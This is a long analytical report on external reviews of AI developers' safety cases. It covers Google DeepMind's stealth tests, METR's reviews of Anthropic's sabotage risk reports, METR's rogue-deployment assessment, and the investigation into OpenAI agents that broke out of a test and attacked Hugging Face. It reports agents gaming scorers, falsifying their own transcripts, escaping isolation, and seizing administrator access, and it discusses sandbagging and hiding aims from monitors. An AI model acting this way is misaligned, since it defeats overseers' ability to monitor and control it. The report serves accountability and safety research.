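A test result supports a claim to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. In an invented example, a model without situational awareness fails a test 95 percent of the time, while a model with situational awareness still fails it 60 percent of the time because it uses the tools badly. A failure favours the claim that the model lacks awareness by 95 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1. Someone who began with even odds should now be about 61 percent confident in that claim. If the aware model failed only 10 percent of the time, the same result would justify about 90 percent confidence.

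The reviewers made this comparison for each set of tests. They published verbal ratings rather than numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show stealth or situational awareness on these tests, but only weak support for the broad claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

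Much of the difference comes from the tests of situational awareness. Nine of the 11 are variations on checking whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers count the whole set as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail for lack of persistence or skill with tools. Nearly every test ran within a single session, although a model in daily use might learn about its surroundings over weeks.

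The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported Google DeepMind's claim, while two gave weak evidence against it. The comparison with humans had few participants, and Google DeepMind itself advised readers to treat it with caution.

These ratings are judgements, and another team might have rated more generously. The two members who did the weighing found that the exercise improved their thinking but its outputs were not directly useful. The overlap among the nine tests is easier to verify than the ratings, because Google DeepMind made its tests public.

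### Three counter-cases

The reviewers organised their strongest objections into three counter-cases. In each, they argue that Google DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

One counter-case disputes using test results to show that a model lacks an ability. A model may sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than it could. Google DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but took no steps to rule it out. The problem is circular, because a model that understands its situation is best able to recognise a test of situational awareness and fail it on purpose. The reviewers suggest methods for drawing out hidden abilities and for examining a model's internal workings.

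The reviewers also argue that tests of behaviour can never be enough for the most dangerous systems, whose engineers typically have to show a probability of failure of around one in a billion. If a model fails a test in all of 50 independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To bring that limit down to one in a billion, testers would need about three billion trials. Success on one of Google DeepMind's tests is far from a disaster, so the two figures measure different things. But the gap shows why a developer would need other kinds of evidence too. The reviewers' standard is also demanding, since no frontier developer could meet it with tests of this kind.

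Another counter-case concerns human oversight. Google DeepMind did not say who approves the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. The reviewers doubt that oversight designed for employees would work as well on AI systems, which act faster and can produce more than people have time to check. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake at once. People checking the work grow tired and come to trust the machine. In one of Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35 to 56 percent of the time.

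The remaining objection is that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. Google DeepMind's paper does not show how the company controls changes between versions, protects its tests from tampering or resists commercial pressure to weaken oversight. Critics from outside the AI safety community make a similar complaint about AI safety cases in general.

The most serious objection concerns oversight. A model would need exceptional stealth only if oversight were good, and Google DeepMind gave almost no evidence that it was. The objection about the organisation is weaker, because the paper was mainly about a set of tests and the company may have described its management elsewhere.

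### One defeater, from claim to answer

Objections to a safety case are easier to answer and harder to ignore when someone records them. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for doing so. The researchers, computer scientists at Iowa State University, based the form on a survey of 46 papers and tried it on safety cases for a small drone and a device made of DNA. They have not yet studied how other people use it.

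The card below applies their template to the claim that oversight works as well on AI agents as on employees. Its content comes from the review, except for the severity and timing, which are illustrative.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is in doubt? | Oversight of AI agents may be weaker than oversight of employees, especially if agents write more code than people can review |
| Who raised it? | Google DeepMind, in its own paper. The reviewers, whose expertise includes safety engineering and machine learning, raised it again |
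| Why does it matter? | Without strong oversight, a model would not need exceptional stealth. Severity: high |
| When does it arise? | Whenever the amount of AI-written code outgrows the time available for review |
| Where does it apply? | Human review of code inside the company |
| How could the developer respond? | By arguing that oversight of AI will be at least as strong, as the reviewers suggest |
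| Status | Open |

Google DeepMind could reject this defeater with reasons, for instance by showing that all AI-written code passes through automatic checks that human-written code does not. It could add evidence by planting faulty changes among ordinary AI-written code and reporting how many its staff catch. Or it could narrow the claim to teams whose agents write no more code than people can read, and state that the safety case does not apply elsewhere. A good enough answer would change the status on the card from open to mitigated. If some risk remained, the status would be residual, and the company would have to explain why that risk was acceptable.

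The company could also withdraw the assumption. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which Barrett, Bloomfield and four others published in August 2026, gives an example. A fictional company, RobotCorp, wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 and starts from Google DeepMind's safety case. Its safety team drops the assumption that oversight works equally well on people and AI, because no measurement could show whether it is true. The team replaces it with a claim that RobotCorp can test, that its checks will catch at least a stated share of deliberately harmful changes without raising more false alarms than its developers can handle.

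This answered four of the ten defeaters against the oversight argument, because all four attacked the idea that a human reviewer could outwit the agent. Three defeaters about timing needed separate answers. For example, the team had argued that RobotCorp would suspend the agent if it caught the agent scheming, but suspending it would not remove harmful code from robots that customers already owned. The team conceded the point, relied on physical limits built into the robots to reduce the danger, and recorded the remaining risk.

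Withdrawal had a drawback for RobotCorp, which had not yet set the share of harmful changes that its checks must catch or gathered any evidence that they could catch that share. The company therefore changed its decision from whether to use the agent to whether to pay for further work on the controls. A real developer with a release date would find that choice hard, which is one reason an objection needs to reach the company early.

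RobotCorp's team kept the assumption on file, marked as withdrawn. Gohar and colleagues favour this practice because an auditor can learn as much from rejected arguments as from accepted ones. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company records many trivial doubts and omits the serious ones so that its case looks thoroughly tested. Outsiders can use a card to check whether the developer gave an objection the uptake that Longino requires, but only if somebody other than the developer can add cards.

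Google DeepMind was open about the weaknesses of its argument, and its paper had already included ten of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list. The company called these ten important but maintained that the case would hold for the near future. It left them unanswered and did not estimate the risk they posed or explain why that risk was acceptable.

### A research paper or a basis for deployment?

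The reviewers judged the case as if Google DeepMind had used it to decide whether to deploy a model, but they could not establish that it had. If the paper was meant only to explore a new kind of argument, the lack of a hazard log is hardly a fault.

There is evidence on both sides. The paper appeared under the names of individual researchers, and its main diagram refers to "AI model X in deployment Y", which suggests a template for later use. The company's September 2025 safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. But the company cited the safety case in its official model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Gemini 2.5* also concludes from tests of stealth and situational awareness that the model had not reached a critical level of capability. At that level, the company could not rule out that a model might significantly undermine human control, even while people monitored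 its output. The company's framework allows external deployment only after an acceptable assessment against such levels.

The tests were therefore part of Google DeepMind's official assessment of a model it released, even if the full argument was not part of the decision. This justifies holding the tests, and the claims that rest on them, to a high standard, but it gives less support to criticism of the paper for lacking engineering documents. The reviewers could have separated these two kinds of finding more clearly.

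The reviewers were also strict about wording. The claim in the diagram is that the model "could not" cause severe harm, while in the paper's abstract the model is "almost certainly incapable" of it, and most of the text is about harm through scheming. A critic who attacks the broadest version of a claim can win too easily. Further reading could not have settled which version was meant, but the reviewers had asked Google DeepMind. From that short exchange, they understood that the company had chosen the broad wording on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whatever the model's aims.

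To counter the authors' confirmation bias, the team set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They also praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and limits, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind alone. But Google DeepMind received this criticism because it had published a detailed argument, and a developer that publishes nothing avoids such a review. *Lessons from External Review* acknowledges that public criticism could discourage developers from sharing their safety cases.

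### No public reply

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review or a revised safety case. It may have replied privately or changed its internal practice, and no law or agreement required it to respond publicly. In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* still described the defeaters as unresolved and called the case unsound. That paper shares two authors with the review, so it does not independently confirm the review's findings.

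The August paper also objects that Google DeepMind's safety case is partly a control argument, one in which safeguards prevent the harm. Google DeepMind presented it as an inability argument, which means that the model could not do severe harm even if it tried. But the conclusion depends on people supervising the model closely enough to catch anything short of exceptional stealth. This matters to customers because they buy the model without Google's staff and procedures. RobotCorp also could not accept a threshold as high as $1 billion when its own limit was a loss of $10 million.

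### The time a review takes

Google DeepMind expected its safety case to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors for four months. A three-month review that began on the day of publication would have left one month to act on the findings. The actual review appeared in April 2026, about seven months after that period ended. By August, the RobotCorp study had to use a hypothetical in which Gemini 2.5 was still Google DeepMind's latest model.

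Much of the delay was avoidable. The reviewers worked part-time, and six people working full-time could in principle do four person-months of work in about three weeks. The reviewers also spent part of their effort reconstructing information that Google DeepMind could have given them, such as a description of the system. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before examining the rest. Three weeks is still far longer than the four business days that SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra, and it leaves no time for the developer to answer the criticism or for the reviewers to consider the answer.

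A developer could save more time by submitting the argument for review before the model is finished. The vague threshold for harm, the undefined setting and the weak analogy with employees did not depend on Gemini 2.5 Pro's test results. Reviewers could have raised these problems months before release, leaving only the results and any late changes to check at the end.

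## METR's confidential reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own and whether they could cause a catastrophe. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long those tasks take humans. Since 2025 it has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, using nonpublic material. In return for this access, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and let Anthropic read each review before publication. *Lessons from External Review* names these reviews as the closest precedent for its own work on Google DeepMind.

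### The pilot review

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined sabotage as harmful actions, such as spoiling safety research or planting hidden weaknesses in code, that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted between conversations. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The company wrote the report as practice for requirements its safety policy might later impose, and released it with an internal review and a review by METR.

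According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the complete draft of the report on 20 August, including the passages it planned to remove from the public version. The team also read the draft internal review, samples of Anthropic's test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's capability thresholds. A few METR staff had already commented informally on earlier drafts.

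METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. Another concerned whether Anthropic had penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. METR asked about this because a model trained this way may stop writing down bad intentions but still have them.

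Anthropic first replied that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. This is the best evidence that access matters, because the relevant facts were in Anthropic's training records and nobody could have discovered the problem from the published text.

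METR tried to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check on a company of Anthropic's size. METR also could not directly verify some of the technical estimates it received.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions in its public report. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had fairly balanced them against the public's interest, and whether any removal affected a point in dispute. METR found the redactions reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked each one. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added that it had shared an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4. Readers can therefore tell that METR saw this estimate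 and considered it important, although Anthropic did not publish the figure.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but disagreed mainly about concealment. Anthropic assumed that a model with a bad aim would have to reason in writing about how to hide it, and that researchers would notice. METR thought a model could learn in training to hide the aim by something like instinct, without any sign of it in the chain of thought. Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests in the same way. If so, it could behave well in Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests for aims that the company did not intend, and behave differently elsewhere. METR considered this a serious weakness in Anthropic's argument but still accepted the conclusion, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

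METR recommended that Anthropic document worrying incidents and share them with reviewers, predict each model's performance, and test its monitoring on deliberately misaligned models. It also wanted tests that could set an upper limit on what more capable models can do.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists three and nine. Anthropic responded to the criticism by addressing many of the objections between the two versions. But METR published only the final list, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic fixed an argument or persuaded METR to drop an objection. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication and made no changes.

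### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and published a *Sabotage Risk Report* for the model shortly afterwards. The report again put the risk at "very low but not negligible". METR received a draft on 11 February and sent back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR updated its review to cover the revised text.

This time METR published reviews of both the original report and the revision, and METR (2026) advises readers to use the review of the original. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revision, lists two significant and six minor issues that METR dropped after Anthropic's changes. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic treated reinforcement learning as the main way a model could acquire dangerous goals, when these could also arise earlier, while the model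 was learning from large amounts of text. Unlike with the pilot, readers can see what METR originally thought and which objections led to changes.

METR read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and a draft internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR accepted all five redactions but thought part of one passage could be public with little harm to the company. It did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the other facts that the company disclosed privately. Checking redactions covers only what a developer wrote down and then removed, so a developer can avoid the check by leaving an awkward fact out of the report.

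Some of the private answers reassured METR. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and reported that the scan had failed on "a small minority" of them. METR learned that the figure was 4 percent and that people had checked those tasks, so it downgraded the issue from significant to minor. It published both facts so that readers could follow its reasoning.

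In another answer, Anthropic disclosed that one of its experiments on covert behaviour had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably less skilled than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had two major disagreements. It thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in five, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide dangerous goals from the assessment.

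The other disagreement was about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three had initially answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible, but they changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them. METR worried that the contact might have pressured them.

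METR recommended that Anthropic test more strictly for dangerous abilities and monitor a larger share of the model's coding work inside the company. It also advised Anthropic to red-team its own review processes and to use several different AI models for important checks, so that the result would not depend on one model's blind spot.

Under the terms of publication, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review or veto its publication entirely. METR explained that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only. Anthropic did not use its veto. METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how the company had trained the model, and stated that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing detail.

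### Anthropic's response to the recommendations

Anthropic published its next risk report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on 7 April, less than four weeks after METR published its advice. It covers Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers. Anthropic does not credit METR for the changes below, and some of the work was probably already under way, so the link to METR's advice is an inference from the report's content.

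| METR's recommendation in March | Anthropic's report in April |
|---|---|
| Red-team the processes that review training and the model's work | Partly followed. Anthropic tested an important part of its training monitoring and published the failures. It had not measured how well it screens training tasks |
| Keep some alignment tests separate from all efforts to improve the model | Largely followed. Anthropic does not develop fixes against its main audits and monitoring, although problems they reveal can prompt a fix |
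| Investigate whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them | Followed, with limits. Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to recognising a test and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour. It relied more on records of real use |
| Use extra training to find out how well the model can hide its reasoning | Mostly declined, with reasons |

Anthropic declined, arguing that the simplest version of this experiment would train a model to evade a monitor that reads its chain of thought. That training might make the model better at concealment, and the result would then exaggerate the danger. Anthropic described a more informative experiment, in which researchers would train a hidden goal into a model and watch it in ordinary use. It had not run this experiment, and it listed the lack of such training as one reason for its limited confidence.

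This is a proper answer by Longino's standard, because Anthropic gave an argument that METR can dispute and was less confident as a result. A critic could still ask why the company did not run the better experiment before using the model.

Some of METR's older advice had less effect. In 2025 it asked for advance predictions and for ways to set an upper limit on a model's abilities. Five months later it still complained that the Opus 4.6 report contained few testable predictions and relied on a small survey.

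Another of METR's objections became moot without Anthropic answering it. METR wanted Anthropic to state that its Opus 4.6 assessment assumed that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale, because another company might have weaker safeguards. The April report left out sabotage at other companies because Anthropic had not made Mythos Preview generally available. A count of resolved issues can therefore overstate how many a developer has answered.

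The April report also disclosed an error that METR had not mentioned in its March review. In about 8 percent of the training episodes for Mythos Preview, the software that assigned rewards had access to the model's chain of thought. The same error had affected the training of Opus 4.6. METR's most productive question in 2025 had been about this kind of reward pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic says it identified errors in its training process while developing Mythos Preview, and a reviewer who depends on a developer's answers cannot learn about errors the developer has not yet noticed.

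### A closer look at the survey

METR returned to the survey in a third review, published on 8 May. Anthropic had issued a broader risk report in February, the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. In one section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, relying mainly on the same survey of 16 employees.

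In March, METR had accepted that all five employees who first gave worrying answers later changed them. While preparing its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) wrote in a summary that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one, a mistake that came to light only because METR examined the same evidence twice. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and it again published two reviews, one of the original and one that assumed the correction.

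The survey's design was a bigger problem than the miscount. The most reassuring answer available was that the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher, which the survey defined as a chance below 50 percent. Employees who put the chance at 45 percent and at 0.1 percent would have had to choose the same answer, so even 16 such answers could not show that the chance was very low. METR recommended an option for chances below 1 percent and a larger sample. It also recommended more neutral wording, because the survey had asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

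METR also disputed that the conclusion followed from the survey, an objection that a better survey would not answer. If AI systems ran all the experiments and wrote all the code while people only chose the direction of research, the work would not be fully automated, but progress could still become dangerously fast.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. It had reasoned similarly in March, when the model had been public for weeks. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but METR had it only because Anthropic had already released the model. A reviewer advising before a release does not have such evidence, and the public bears the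 risk while the evidence accumulates.

Anthropic still held a veto over the May review but, to its credit, let METR publish a finding that the company's evidence was inadequate. However, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews, so they don't show how Anthropic would respond to a review that found one of its models too dangerous.

Further reviews are not guaranteed. Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the company's board, may request an external review of such reports. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Trust had not requested one for this report, and he urged it to do so next time. The same month, Anthropic announced plans in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* for METR to review two security incidents independently. In one, Claude Mythos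 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a British government test.

### The Frontier Risk Report

A review of a developer's report starts from the developer's argument, whereas *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, presents METR's own assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI.

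METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether agents were able to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. The assessment covered each company's internal use of AI between 16 February and 16 March and was not tied to any model release. This matters because a model can pose risks inside a company long before its release, or even if it is never released.

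METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it survive a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change within months as the agents improved. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents facing hard tasks often deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to seem to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. It found that the companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and could fail. METR gave little weight to artificial tests of whether a model would misbehave, which is consistent with its doubts about Anthropic's assessments.

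METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

This gave METR more control over its conclusions than it had in its reviews for Anthropic, but each company could still leave without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information, and could remove or anonymise non-public details about itself. METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that several interesting details had been removed without a notice to readers.

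Companies' right to leave silently could mislead readers more than any redaction. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have assumed that only four took part. Nothing suggests this happened, but the agreement was designed to keep outsiders from finding out if it had.

### Trust and goodwill

Anthropic's veto over METR's reviews creates a similar problem. If an evaluator completed 100 reviews, 80 favourable to the developer and 20 unfavourable, and the developer blocked 15 of the unfavourable ones, the public would see 85 reviews, 94 percent of them favourable. Readers could then overestimate how often the evaluator supported the developer, even if every published review were honest.

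METR had a partial defence against this. Anthropic allowed it to disclose that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if no review appeared. The four-company assessment had no such protection if a company left early, but once a company had approved the use of its information, it could not block the report.

METR also has its own incentive to be careful, because it needs developers to invite it back. The Frontier Risk Report openly describes how this affected METR's choices. METR offered companies the silent exit partly to maintain good working relationships, and it challenged redactions only when it considered the matter fairly important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, although customers and governments might have found them useful.

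None of this shows that METR's conclusions are wrong, and METR stands by them. Leaving out a poorly supported claim is ordinary caution. But readers can see neither the omitted claims nor the evidence, so they cannot tell whether METR left something out from caution or diplomacy. METR's funding does not come from fees for these reviews, but that would not remove the pressure to be diplomatic, because METR needs access from developers.

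The usual defense of confidentiality is that companies will not show their training methods to an outsider who might publish them, and that some details could help people misuse a model. This is largely right. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case were free to publish what they liked, but they could not find out whether the company had a hazard log. METR accepted restrictions and got Anthropic to re-examine its training records and rewrite parts of its reports.

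But the reply justifies keeping a developer's secrets, not letting the developer control a review's conclusions. Marked redactions are enough to protect training methods, and for the Frontier Risk Report four large companies shared their internal models without the power to veto publication. It is less clear whether they would also have accepted a public list of participants. METR let companies withdraw without public notice to win their cooperation, and some might have refused to take part without that option. METR could improve this arrangement modestly by announcing the participants at the start and letting any company leave later without giving a reason, so that the public would know who had left.

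## The investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well two of its models could exploit flaws in software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. AI agents that were meant to work in isolation began to exchange messages, gained access to the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own test on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

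METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports had mostly concerned what a model might do. In this case, a safeguard had already failed, and the outside investigators had to find out what the agents had done and why. METR had just called for such investigations. The Decoder reported that METR wanted AI companies to keep records of misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally through independent researchers.

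### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it valued at about $400,000. This free access probably put less pressure on METR than a fee would have, although the team could not have analysed the records in time without it.

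OpenAI planned a single two-day visit but invited the team back twice, partly because the team stated in its drafts which conclusions the evidence could not support.

| Visit | Records the team had | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and on the last day the full contents of the main message board | Little with confidence, because it did not know how complete the records were |
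| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time to analyse them | The transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | The transcripts covered slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board |

The team found the gap in its transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team traced only three of them to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity, and collected more transcripts. With the larger set, the team matched 99 messages out of 100 to the agents that likely wrote them.

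The first 285 transcripts came from OpenAI's own search for signs of intrusion. The later set came from a search for every agent that had used the board, which was close to a method METR had proposed. The additional transcripts changed the findings, because the team learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. This is a good example of uptake, since METR stated a weakness in the evidence and OpenAI supplied better evidence before either published.

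The team still depended on OpenAI for every file because it could not search the company's systems itself. It also could not run new experiments on the research model that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers' access to the model too.

### Reading the records with AI

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), too much for three people to read in six days. The team gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched the transcripts, picked out passages and wrote summaries. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents.

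METR disclosed the problems this caused. One of its agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR's agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, far more than the team could check. METR noticed no deliberate lies in it but could not rule them out.

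These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. If an agent reports that a record was falsified, a person can check the transcript. A finding that something was rare is harder to verify. METR reported that the attacking agents seldom tried to deceive people, but a reviewing model that overlooked or excused deception would have produced the same result.

In March, METR had advised Anthropic to use several different AI models for important checks. METR could have repeated the search for deception with another company's model, but OpenAI would have had to expose confidential transcripts to a competitor. A model with published weights, running on OpenAI's own computers, might have avoided this.

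### What the inquiry could not cover

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the team to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gave the same dates. In the full report, the agreed period begins on 26 June, although nearly all the records date from 7 July or later.

The limits on the questions mattered more than the dates. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, cooperation between agents and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test had contributed. The agreement excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had responded.

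These exclusions kept the investigators from examining OpenAI's own conduct. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explained that the company had missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The details come from OpenAI's technical report. An internal team saw agents using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of test that later produced the attack, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They repaired the service, and testing resumed on 7 July.

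OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its account, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it in a public report. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. An investigator could test that explanation by interviewing those leaders and reading their messages, but METR's team had no mandate to do so.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR secured the right to describe the investigation's scope and terms, and it stated on the first page that, apart from marked passages, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage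 other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

### Where the two reports differ

METR and OpenAI both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI had read METR's drafts, but METR had not seen OpenAI's report and had no mandate to check the claims in it. The reports agree on the outline of the attack, and they agree that many agents had tasks that were probably impossible and looked for ways to cheat. They disagree on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face and on whether the agents corrupted the records.

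OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks, but METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had already worked out the answer they were supposed to capture, but wrongly believed the scorer would reject it unless they appeared to have obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary the company published the same day, is closer to METR's account. It says that in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct answer, because of what they believed about the scorer.

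The remedy depends on what the agents are trying to do. A developer can block access to the answers if agents are trying to get them, but agents that try to fool whatever is checking their work may also try to fool a safety monitor.

The disagreement about records is more serious. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of its set, in which agents had falsified a command or its result. In one, the agent appears to run a command to print "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" as the output. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, and METR warned it might have missed subtler ones. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the one METR reviewed, but METR believed it was working from the genuine transcripts.

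OpenAI's report does not explain the difference, although METR had submitted a draft with this finding a week before publication. Since OpenAI's new safeguards depend heavily on monitoring, customers and regulators need to know whether an agent can falsify what the monitors read. The two organisations could have exchanged final drafts and published a short list of their remaining disagreements, with each side's reasons.

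OpenAI also called the incident an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of events. But its own review found that cheating and serious unauthorised communication had both increased during training that contributed to the main model, which weakens that claim. The full attack may still have been rare, but METR could not examine whether it was part of a pattern, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account.

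### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the test, shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights. It then isolated its research computers more strictly and began extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing, where coverage had been limited. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The company is also defining who may stop a test when a model misbehaves, which addresses the confusion of June and July.

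These changes are substantial, but they are not responses to METR, whose agreement excluded remedies. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because engineers who know how an incident unfolded can usually build something that would have caught it. Outside tests of the monitoring are more informative when they use misbehaviour that its designers have not seen.

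### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the inquiry into the attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but had not said what he had done wrong. He replied that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the true reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied having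 shared the company's intellectual property. In an open letter, the three said that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Russian news site The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* ("OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers for 'breach of trust'").

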